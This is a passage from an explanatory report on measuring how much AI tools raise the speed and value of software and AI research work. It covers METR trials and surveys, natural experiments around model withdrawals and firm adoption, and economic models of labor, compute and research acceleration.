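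Another definition avoids this problem by measuring how much longer the engineer would need without AI to produce equally valuable work. By that definition, the value uplift is +41% with either formula, because 11.3 hours of unaided work would match eight hours with AI. A company might prefer this definition for estimating how many extra staff its AI replaces, but it would need the first definition to estimate how much more progress it is making.

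### Tasks that nobody would do by hand

The uplift on new tasks is most misleading for tasks that people do only because AI has made them faster, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compares the effect of AI to making a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota. Toyota owners who trade up are better off, but by less than the old price difference, since otherwise they would have bought the Cadillac before.

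Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. Without ChatGPT, the tasks in that eight-hour day would take almost 16 hours, a twofold speedup. The value produced may have risen by much less, because a person who never used to spend whole days on such reviews presumably had better things to do. We can infer from their choices only that the reviews are worth at least five minutes of other work and no more than eight hours of it. ChatGPT could therefore have multiplied the value of the day's work by anywhere from about 1 to about 2.

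Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives examples from METR, including a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check and a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Such work still has some value. Kwa reasons that if AI makes people 25 times as fast at writing a piece of code and they choose to write it, then for each hour it would take without AI, the code must be worth at least 4% as much as an hour's worth of the core code they would otherwise write by hand.

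Tasks that people would not have done without AI seem to be common. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), 3.5 of the 8 pull requests that one staff member assessed were such tasks, and they accounted for about 47% of the time the staff member's work would have taken by hand. Anthropic (2025) reported that 27% of its staff's work with Claude would not have been done otherwise, although its *Claude at Work Survey* offered only answers in bands 20 points wide. Epoch AI cites METR's argument when it warns that its own estimates of the effort OpenAI's Codex software would have taken without AI are only an upper bound on the time saved.

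Work that people would not otherwise have done can also be important. One engineer Anthropic interviewed built a complex user interface with Claude and said they could not have done it themselves. The uplift on new tasks like this is undefined, however useful the interface is, because there is no completion time without AI to compare with.

The mix of tasks can change even within a category of work. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that using Claude raises aggregate productivity by about 17%. They weighted occupational tasks by how common they were before AI, which should give a low figure. But they took their fivefold speed-up from requests people sent to Claude. A translator might save 80% of the time on a paragraph they give to Claude without saving 80% on every legal document and news report in the same category. METR therefore thinks 17% is probably too high.

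### When people misjudge where AI helps

Suppose the engineer in METR's first example enjoys coding with AI so much that they move two hours a day from documents to pull requests. They now finish two documents and 12 pull requests. The uplift on new tasks rises to +75%, but value is only 22% higher than before AI. That is below the supposed minimum of 33%, and the engineer would have produced more value by keeping the old mix.

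The result would be worse if the AI slowed the engineer down without their noticing, as happened to many developers in METR's first trial. If each pull request took 1.25 hours with AI and the engineer still moved the two hours, they would finish two documents and 4.8 pull requests. The uplift would be −11% on old tasks, −15% on new tasks and −23% in value, so METR's inequality would no longer hold.

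Kwa finds it easy to believe that people spend more time coding because it has become more fun. METR adds that people may use AI where it does not yet help because they expect to get better at using it. That could be a sensible investment, but it would lower the measured value uplift in the meantime.

### Where the trials fall

METR thinks the developers in its two 2025 trials probably chose tasks somewhere between the old mix and the new one. The coin flip that decided whether they could use AI on a task gave them a reason to do so. Suppose a feature would take 20 hours by hand and one hour with AI. A developer who submits it to the trial can expect to spend 10.5 hours on it. If they think it is worth 15 hours of their time, they will submit it, even though they wouldn't build it by hand. If they think it is worth only five, they will leave it out, even though they would build it with AI.

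In METR's first trial, the mix of tasks was probably close to what it had been before AI, because AI did not seem to be changing which tasks people worked on. By the second trial, agents had changed which tasks some developers attempted, so it is harder to tell how much the withheld tasks matter. If a developer would otherwise have done a withheld task by hand, leaving it out misses a real saving. But if they would never have spent 20 hours on it by hand, the task may be worth little more than the two hours it takes with AI, and counting it as a tenfold speed-up would exaggerate the benefit.

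Researchers chose the tasks in the other time-based trials, such as the toy web server and METR's fine-tuning script, so those tasks represent neither the mix of work people did before AI nor the mix they do now. The estimated gain for a whole job also depends on whether one uses the tasks' share of working time before AI or their share now. If AI makes people five times as fast at tasks that took 10% of their time before AI, the uplift on old tasks is 8.7%. If those tasks take 10% of their time now, the uplift on new tasks is 40%. If the share was 10% both before and after, the formula in Cunningham gives a gain in value of about 17%.

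Cui and colleagues randomly assigned developers instead of tasks, so the developers could change what they worked on. But the study counted pull requests, which can overstate the gain in value. In METR's first example, the number of pull requests doubles while value rises by 41%.

### Asking people about value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the value of their work. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. It also asked how many copies of them, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI.

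The median answers to the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median gain in speed was 3 times. METR had expected speed to be higher, because people take on more low-value tasks when AI makes them quick, and was surprised that the gap was not larger. For example, an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would take 30 times as long by hand has a speed-up factor of 3.9 for the week, even if the website has little value.

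METR intended the answers to its questions about months and the fraction of value to match, but they differed noticeably. Diminishing returns might explain part of the difference. If a second month of unaided work adds less than the first, a person who would need two months to match their AI-assisted output could still produce more than half of that output in one month.

The median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a multiplier of 2.5 in March 2027. METR notes that the 1.3 figure is consistent with what developers in its 2025 trial believed about their speed. Since AI had in fact slowed those developers down, the match does little to show that the estimates are accurate.

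METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's professional contacts. About 2% of those it emailed responded, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI. It paid roughly 70% of the participants, an average of $200 each. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. People who used AI more reported larger gains, so the medians would be too high if the sample included too many heavy users.

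To catch careless answers, METR gave each response points for signs of poor quality. Respondents got three points for claiming more experience with AI agents than with AI tools in general, and three for answers implying that AI had made them faster but less productive, or slower but more productive. Smaller inconsistencies, such as a large gap between the answers about months and about copies, added one point. METR removed 10 of the 359 responses for having too many points. About a third of responses had none. The most common problem was a breakdown of working time that added up to far more than 100%.

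Most of the main results barely changed when METR made the filter stricter or looser, though the median for speed changed more. Answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated. These checks can identify inattentive respondents, but someone who sincerely and consistently overestimates AI would pass them all.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who gave answers of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two. These were the most extreme claims in the survey, so they are weak evidence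 about whether a typical answer of 2x is too high.

METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. They knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, which may have made their answers more realistic. Other possible explanations are that they overcorrected or that their work gave them fewer chances to benefit from AI. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

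### What it would take to measure value

Of the three measures, value uplift comes closest to a person's contribution to research progress, because it accounts for what people do with the time they save. It still leaves out research that AI does by itself and changes in how a company organizes its work.

No published trial appears to have measured value uplift directly in machine learning research. Such a trial would need to let participants choose their own projects and work either with or without AI for long enough to change what they attempt. Someone would then have to judge what their work was worth, which can take a long time because a promising method may fail on a larger model and a negative result may save a company months of wasted effort.

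Such a trial would also need many people. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation above the average produces 2.7 times as much value in six months as a typical one. If AI raised value by 41%, the trial would need about 130 researchers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The comparison group would have to work without AI for six months.

Smaller studies tend to leave out at least one of these elements. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a 100-minute session in which 12 researchers did tasks with AI. The session had no comparison group without AI, and nobody independently scored the quality of the results.

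Prices might be an easier way to measure value. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests measuring how much revenue people generate with AI or how much they would pay for the latest model. Anthropic compared tasks that people did in Claude Code with freelance job postings, and estimated that the value of a typical task had risen by about 25% over seven months. But a job posting reflects what someone would pay a freelancer for similar work, and many Claude Code users would never have paid anyone to do their tasks. The estimate could therefore overstate the value of Cadillac tasks, as the uplift on new tasks does.

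The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had Claude estimate the salaries and partly because employers, not employees, get most of the benefit. It suggests asking employers how much money they would accept to lose the tools for a month, then taking the tools away in some randomly chosen cases so that the answers have consequences. The amount a frontier company named would reflect everything its researchers do with AI, without anyone timing tasks or grading papers. But it would also include the cost of disrupting projects that the company had planned around AI, so it could be much higher than the value AI adds in a normal month.

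## Evidence from withdrawals, rollouts and work records

A US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after its release. The model came back on July 1, so users went without it for almost three weeks, and nobody had to pay them to do so. Economists call such an event a natural experiment. No researcher randomized access, but the date of the order was unrelated to how well any particular developer's work was going, so it could partly substitute for random assignment.

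Comparing people's work before and after an event does not isolate the event's effect, because other things change over the same weeks. Researchers usually also follow a group that the event did not affect and subtract that group's change from the affected group's, a method called difference-in-differences. Here are invented figures for the number of tasks two companies finish each month when only one adopts AI.

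| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that adopts AI | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Company that does not | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Estimated effect | | | +20 |

The estimate assumes that the first company would have gained 10 tasks without AI, as the second did. If it would instead have grown by 12.5%, the same percentage as the second company, the effect would be 17.5 tasks. Random assignment makes the two groups' expected trends equal in a trial, but a researcher using a natural experiment has to argue that the trends would have been equal without AI.

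### Losing Fable 5

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the withdrawal to study developers on GitHub. Anthropic's Claude Code can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped write it. Hua used these lines to identify 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who had used Claude Opus 4.8 but never named Fable 5.

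The Fable 5 users kept working with AI during the suspension. About 75% of their pull requests that credited Claude named Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released less than two weeks before Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had scored 69% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, and Fable 5 had scored 80%. The study therefore compares two strong models, as METR's pilot did, and does not measure what developers would lose without any AI.

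Hua's main outcome was whether a pull request was merged, or accepted into the project, within seven days. The regression was:

merged = developer + day + β₀ × before release + β₁ × first access + β₃ × access restored + ε

The left side is 1 for a merged pull request and 0 otherwise. The developer term accounts for lasting differences between developers, and the day term accounts for anything that affected everyone that day. The β terms apply only to Fable 5 users and measure each period relative to the suspension. The estimated effect of access is the average of β₁ and β₃.

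That average was 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Fable 5 appeared in 82% of developers' Claude-credited pull requests before the suspension and 27% afterwards. Adjusting for these usage rates gives an effect of 2.7 points for a pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

β₀ provides a check on the method. Nobody had Fable 5 before its release or during the suspension, so β₀ should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. That is compatible with zero, but also with the two groups drifting apart by more than the effect Hua was trying to measure.

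The groups might have diverged because one consisted of people who adopted a new model within three days. If some users had kept Fable 5, Hua could have compared early adopters who lost it with those who did not. According to the law firm Steptoe, the order restricted access only by foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut the model off for everyone.

The choice of outcome is a bigger limitation. Of the merged pull requests in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own author, so a merge mostly shows that the developer considered the work finished. Even during the suspension, Fable 5 users got about 92% of their pull requests merged within a week, so the rate could rise by only about eight points. A developer who finished the same work in half the time would have the same merge rate. The merge rates are therefore compatible with the time savings that METR's pilot found for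 Fable 5.

Developers averaged 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during its suspension and 5.2 afterwards. If they had been much slower without it, the average might have fallen during the suspension. However, only 2% of the pull requests they opened after Fable 5 returned named it. If those were of ordinary size and Fable 5 halved the time they took, it would have saved about 1% of working time. Most of the others named no model, so it is unknown how many of them used Fable 5.

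Hua also examined ordinary upgrades, where developers chose when to switch. Across five upgrades, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Across six, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who did not (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). This is better evidence against a large jump in output, but it covers only the first week with each new model, and people may need longer to change what they attempt. The paper's title, which says developers did not get more work done, makes a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

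A complete loss of AI would come closer to the comparison that an attribution rule needs. Hua cites research on Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. After the ban, the overall output of experienced developers in Italy did not change relative to that of developers in other European countries. However, other AI tools remained available, and ChatGPT could do much less of a developer's work then than it can now.

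### Firms that adopted AI at different times

Companies introduce AI far more often than they lose it, and they introduce it at different times. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses these differences in timing to study software engineering, with data from Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks engineering teams' work. The August version of the paper covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. At each point in that period, it compares firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not yet adopted it.

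| Outcome | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Issues resolved | No significant change | No significant change |

All three increases in code were statistically significant for agents, but only the increase in commits was significant for assistants, which suggest code as people type or chat.

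The last row comes closest to measuring finished software. Teams list their planned work as "issues" in a program called Jira, and normally resolve an issue once the code is in use. For agents, the data rule out an increase in output of more than 12%, well below the 30% increase in code. More code per issue could mean that issues had become bigger, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each one would take an engineer. They found no change in the average predicted time.

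They attribute the gap mainly to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments. The programmer Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports figures from Chen and Stratton's November revision. Pull requests took 56% longer to get approved after submission. Firms also appeared to move people towards reviewing, with an estimated 23% less labour going into coding and 43% more into review. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

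The November revision also changed the main result. The estimated increase in resolved issues became 13.7%, a borderline result but above the 12% that the August version treated as the limit. The increase in lines of code went from 30% to 44%. The new data run until August 2026 and cover 655 firms, so the agents may have improved, the firms may have learned to use them, or the mix of firms may have changed. In any of these cases, an estimate of what AI does for a company can go out of date within months.

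All these figures depend on the assumption that adopters and non-adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that the date of adoption depends largely on how long a firm's legal approval, security checks and pilots take, which should have little to do with its growth. That is plausible for a delay of a few months, but less convincing if a firm buys agents because it is about to start a big project, since its engineers would then have written more code anyway.

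Engineers at the comparison firms may have used AI too. In earlier work with Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from the start of a business license for GitHub Copilot or Cursor. An engineer at a firm with no license could still use a chatbot on a personal account, which would make the measured effect too small. As more firms adopt agents, fewer are left to compare them with, much as METR ran out of developers willing to work without AI.

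Other researchers have found a similar gap between code and finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, they also estimated that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. The increase attributed to AI would therefore be up to six times as large if measured by coding activity instead of releases.

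Researchers can compare the same engineers at one company before and after they adopt AI, but the engineers choose for themselves whether to adopt it. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, a study of Microsoft's rollout in early 2026, tries to account for that choice.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studies engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's agent during one week of January and forecasts how many pull requests they would have merged without these tools. The forecast is based on 461 days of earlier data and on colleagues who never used either tool. It would still be wrong if the engineers had started using agents because they had a lot of code to write that winter.

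Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) address that problem in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*. They followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and compared each engineer's weeks of heavy and light Copilot use. The comparison controls for coding time because people may use Copilot more in the weeks when they work hardest. Interpreting the result as an effect of Copilot still requires assuming that no unmeasured factor, such as unusually easy tasks, raised both Copilot use and output in the same week.

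It is also hard to tell from a rollout which model caused a change in output. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), developers at one company completed 1.5 times as many pull requests three months after adopting AI and twice as many after nine. By then they had both more practice and newer models, and the study could not separate the effects of successive model generations from those of other changes over the same months.

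### Who set the record

Unlike these studies, the NanoGPT speedrun is specifically about machine learning research. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Every record comes with its code and usually an explanation of the idea behind it.

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. With help from Claude Code, METR (2026) classified the records by how original each idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a newly released software library, accounted for a factor of about 21. Since speed-ups multiply, that leaves a factor of about 1.5 for deep ideas and breakthroughs. But a contribution's effect on the contest can differ greatly from its importance elsewhere.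 The one breakthrough, a training method called Muon, was later used in much larger models, including Kimi K2.

The official history credits four of the records to AI agents, each alongside a person. METR judged none of the four to be deep, but it did not consider them clearly different from recent human entries. One agent, Station, found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months.

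AI is credited with four of the 77 records, or about 5%, but its contribution depends on when someone else would have found the same improvements, which the leaderboard does not record. Suppose an agent takes 2% off the training time on March 1. If a person would have had the idea on March 15, the record at the end of March would have been the same without the agent, so the share attributable to AI for that month is zero. If nobody else would have found it all year, the agent deserves credit for the whole 2%.

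The count can also be too low. A person who used a chatbot to write or debug their entry may appear as its only author. And once an agent has set a record, everyone else builds on it, so no one can observe how the contest would have gone without the agent.

Lists of records also omit failed attempts. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect describes how agents beat people on another version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time. Over two weeks, agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 hours of chip time. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. A list of records would show that improvement but not how many runs it took. People might also have found an improvement with that much chip time.

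METR has tried to estimate how much human work such improvements take. According to The Decoder, it interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for every 1% of speed-up, and the contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. By that estimate, a person would need about 32 hours to replace an agent's 2% improvement. METR considers the figure very uncertain, and nobody knows whether anyone would have done that work without the agent.

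Another approach is to start agents from an old record and measure how far they improve on it. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, Fable 5 began at 3,290 steps and reached 2,726 in about nine days, 82% of the way to the human record of 2,600. The models may have learned some of the human solutions in training, which METR warns is hard to rule out. Even without that problem, the experiment would show only what agents can do alone, and the share of progress attributable to AI also depends on what people would have done without them.

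### Estimating hours that nobody worked

Epoch AI tried to estimate how long work by engineers at a frontier company would have taken without AI. It examined the pull requests that 41 of the core contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged into its public code repository between April 2025 and June 2026. It asked three AI models how long each change would have taken one experienced engineer who knew the code but had no AI, and used the middle estimate. It then divided those hours evenly among the days on which the contributor had worked on the change.

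| Period | Days with code changes | Share of days with at least 24 hours of estimated work |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work in a day by hand, so the rise suggests that AI was helping more. The initial 2% represents only two days, and the increase since the following quarter is much larger.

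The three models ranked the changes by size in largely the same order, but for a typical pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If every estimate were half the correct value, the share for the last quarter would be 25% instead of 8%. METR had found that AI estimates based on full records of coding sessions were within a factor of two or three of people's own estimates. Epoch AI points out that this does not validate its figures, because its models were given only the finished changes.

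Even with more accurate estimates, Epoch could not calculate a speed-up factor, because it does not know how long the engineers worked or how many of the changes were Cadillac tasks that they would not have done by hand. The same problem affects Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI.

### Compared with a randomized trial

| Evidence | Main risk of bias | Scale | Closeness to frontier research |
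|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | Who took part and which tasks they chose | 16 developers, 246 tasks | Open-source software, including machine learning libraries |
| Hua | Early adopters may follow a different trend | 297 developers who lost Fable 5 | Public projects of all kinds |
| Chen and Stratton | Firms may adopt AI when their work is changing anyway | 718 firms | Commercial software |
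| NanoGPT records | No comparison; failures and uncredited AI use are missing | 77 records | Training research on a small model |
| Epoch AI | Wrong estimates, and work that nobody would have done by hand | 41 engineers | Product engineering at a frontier company |

The larger studies improve on METR's trial less than their size suggests, because more data do not remove bias. Chen and Stratton also have far fewer independent observations than workers, because each firm chose when to adopt AI for all its engineers. The Fable 5 withdrawal was a single event, so anything else that affected Fable 5 users differently from other developers during those 19 days would distort the result, however many developers Hua had followed.

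The NanoGPT and Codex records come closer to frontier research than the other evidence, but neither includes a group of people working without AI. Trials could test the substitutes for such a group. For example, METR's first trial recorded how long developers took on 110 tasks without AI, so researchers could compare those times with estimates from Epoch's models. That would show how accurate the estimates are for ordinary programming tasks, but not whether OpenAI's engineers would have taken on the same work without AI.

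A frontier company could also randomize a rollout it was already planning. If it gave a new model to a random half of its research teams two weeks before the others, it would avoid the problem of early adopters with little disruption. The teams waiting would still have the previous model, as most of the developers who lost Fable 5 did.

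## From faster researchers to faster model progress

Suppose a frontier company randomized a rollout and found that its researchers worked 1.8 times as fast with the new model, the factor METR found in its pilot. The company's models would probably not improve 1.8 times as fast. The trial may have covered only part of the researchers' job, and a company needs chips as well as researchers to improve a model.

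### Coding is only part of the job

If a researcher spends half of a ten-hour day coding and AI makes coding eight times as fast, the five hours of coding shrink to about 38 minutes. The other five hours stay the same, so the day's work takes 5.6 hours, a speed-up factor of 1.78. More generally, if AI makes a share s of the work g times as fast:

overall speed-up factor = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ g)

Even instant coding would give this researcher a factor of only 2. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

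The formula assumes that researchers keep the same mix of work. If they write much more code because coding takes less time, their value uplift also depends on how valuable the extra code is.

### Eight times as much code

In July 2026, Kwa argued that the eightfold rise in code per engineer reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* probably means AI has more than doubled what each researcher achieves. Kwa defines a doubling as the gain researchers would get from doing everything, including thinking and talking, twice as fast.

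The simplest version of the argument uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard way for economists to describe output that needs more than one input:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code is multiplied by M and other work stays the same, research output is multiplied by M^β. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people say is reasonable when asked. With M at 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

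This is much more than 1.78 because Kwa starts from eight times as much code, whereas the 1.78 figure assumes coding that is eight times as fast. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, researchers who coded eight times as fast would write only 1.78 times as much code, and no coding speed would let them write more than twice as much. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that the mix of work has changed. If researchers choose their work sensibly, it also means that they found much of the extra code worth writing.

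Kwa then varied the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other work. It is 0 if the two must be used in fixed proportions, 1 in the Cobb-Douglas function, and higher if one can easily replace the other. For each value, Kwa calculated what would have had to happen for code output to rise eightfold.

| Elasticity | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
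|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift is similar whether code is a good or a poor replacement for other work. If it is a poor replacement, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding much faster for them to produce eight times as much code even with less time spent on it. That speed-up frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, researchers code nearly all day, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code.

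This stability is partly a coincidence. In Kwa's approximation, the elasticity matters least when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4. At a factor of 8, raising the elasticity by one changes the uplift by about 2%. At a factor of 20, the change is more than 40%, so the argument will get weaker if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

Kwa also considered the possibility that AI helps less with high-stakes code, such as the code for a large experiment. In one version, AI makes low-stakes code 9.4 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.1 times as fast. The uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the versions Kwa finds plausible.

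### Objections to the code argument

All these calculations treat a line of code written today as equal to a line written before AI. Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa found that the ten developers in METR's first trial who had completed tasks both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by a factor of 1.83, its staff produce only about 4.4 times as much code after adjusting for the extra lines. The model with high-stakes and low-stakes code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08, so this correction alone could bring the result below two.

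Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the recent growth in code per person, which was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models did not seem much wordier than the older ones. But people who no longer have time to read the code may let it become more bloated.

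Some of the extra code may also come from low-value Cadillac tasks or from people coding for fun. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, agreed that a doubling was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single metric. Rush suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same purpose and that about half of the code might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, for which the square-root formula gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush was also less sure than Kwa that Anthropic had counted the right people.

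That last point matters because not all of Anthropic's contributors work on research. New code for a product such as Claude Code may bring in customers without improving the next model. A researcher's uplift could be above the company average for code or well below it.

Kwa's figure may also be too low, because it assumes that AI does not help at all with work other than coding. If AI made that work even 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

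Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. It is hard to be confident that the true figure is above 2, because two modest corrections would bring the estimate below that, and Anthropic has not published the data needed to make them. Anthropic could easily do some of this work, for example by having an AI remove as many lines as possible from samples of old and new code without changing what the code does, then comparing how much is left.

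### Researchers also need compute

Testing ideas takes compute, so if AI helps everyone write experiments twice as fast, the company may just have a longer queue for its chips. The Cobb-Douglas function can describe this too, with research labor and compute as the inputs:

research progress = labor^a × compute^(1 − a)

The weight a is the importance of labor. If a is 1, progress is proportional to labor. If a is 0.5, labor and compute matter equally, and progress rises with the square root of labor when compute is fixed. If compute is a strict limit, extra labor adds nothing. The table shows how much faster research would get in each case if compute stayed the same.

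| Labor multiplied by | Progress proportional to labor | Equal weights | Compute a strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.34 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Neither extreme is realistic. Researchers need experiments to learn whether a method works, but they can get more out of the same chips by trying ideas on small models first, stopping failing runs early and finding bugs before a run begins.

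The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Kwa cites, has suggested weights of roughly 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. A labor factor of 1.8 then makes research 1.38 times as fast, and Kwa's 2.83 makes it 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take a labor factor of about 3.5. Cotra (2026) uses equal weights in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and doubling the speed would then take a factor of 4. Both sets of weights are assumptions chosen for rough calculations.

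The choice of function matters more than the small difference in weights. Any Cobb-Douglas function implies that enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. Suppose the weights are equal but the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 instead of 1. A labor factor of 1.8 then makes research 1.29 times as fast, close to the Cobb-Douglas figure of 1.34. But a labor factor of 10 makes research only 1.8 times as fast, compared with 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas, and even unlimited labor could not make it more than twice as fast. Evidence from a period when AI helped a little would therefore hardly distinguish between the two functions, even though their predictions differ greatly when AI helps a lot.

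People who think labor can replace compute tend to have small experiments in mind. If a method that works on a small model usually works on a large one, good judgment about what to test saves a lot of compute. But if methods often fail at full size, a company has to test them at that size, and it has enough chips for only a limited number of large runs a year. It is hard to tell from the industry's history whether labor can replace compute, because companies have hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time.

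How much AI contributes to research also affects whether AI progress could accelerate itself. A July 2026 piece in METR's *Notes* by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discusses a new paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. For illustration, suppose each doubling of AI capability also doubles the labor available for research, while compute stays fixed. If labor and compute are weighted equally, research becomes 1.41 times as fast. The next doubling of capability will arrive sooner than the last if it takes 1.3 times as much research, but if it takes 1.6 times as much, it will arrive later and the acceleration will fade.

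In practice, compute is also growing. Kwa says it triples every year, which with a weight of 0.45 multiplies the combined research input by about 1.6 a year without any help from AI. In Kwa's example, compute grows eightfold in two years while AI makes researchers 3.5 times as productive. Research would then be about five times as fast, but AI would account for only a factor of two.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

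Kwa cites a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff in which the median answer was that AI had multiplied their output by four. Another Anthropic survey, which covered heavy users of AI, found a median multiplier of 2 and a mean above 3, according to *wunan's shortform*. The gap suggests that a few people reported very large gains.

It is unclear what staff meant by "four times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a demanding interpretation, under which Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff lost all their AI tools but did everything, from meetings to thinking, four times as fast. The author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely.

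With either set of weights for labor and compute, a labor factor of four would make research at least twice as fast. But in April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, put the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling attributable to AI, and said that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment. Staff may have meant that they produced four times as much work, but that not all of it was as valuable as their earlier work. Or they may have overestimated the gain, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

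Anthropic cited one of these surveys as evidence in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR reviewed that part of the report and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. It also pointed to its earlier findings that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

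METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning, which focused on whether AI could fully automate research, because AI might substantially accelerate research long before that. METR would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

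Outsiders could not have done the same review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey itself.

### A threshold at twice the pace

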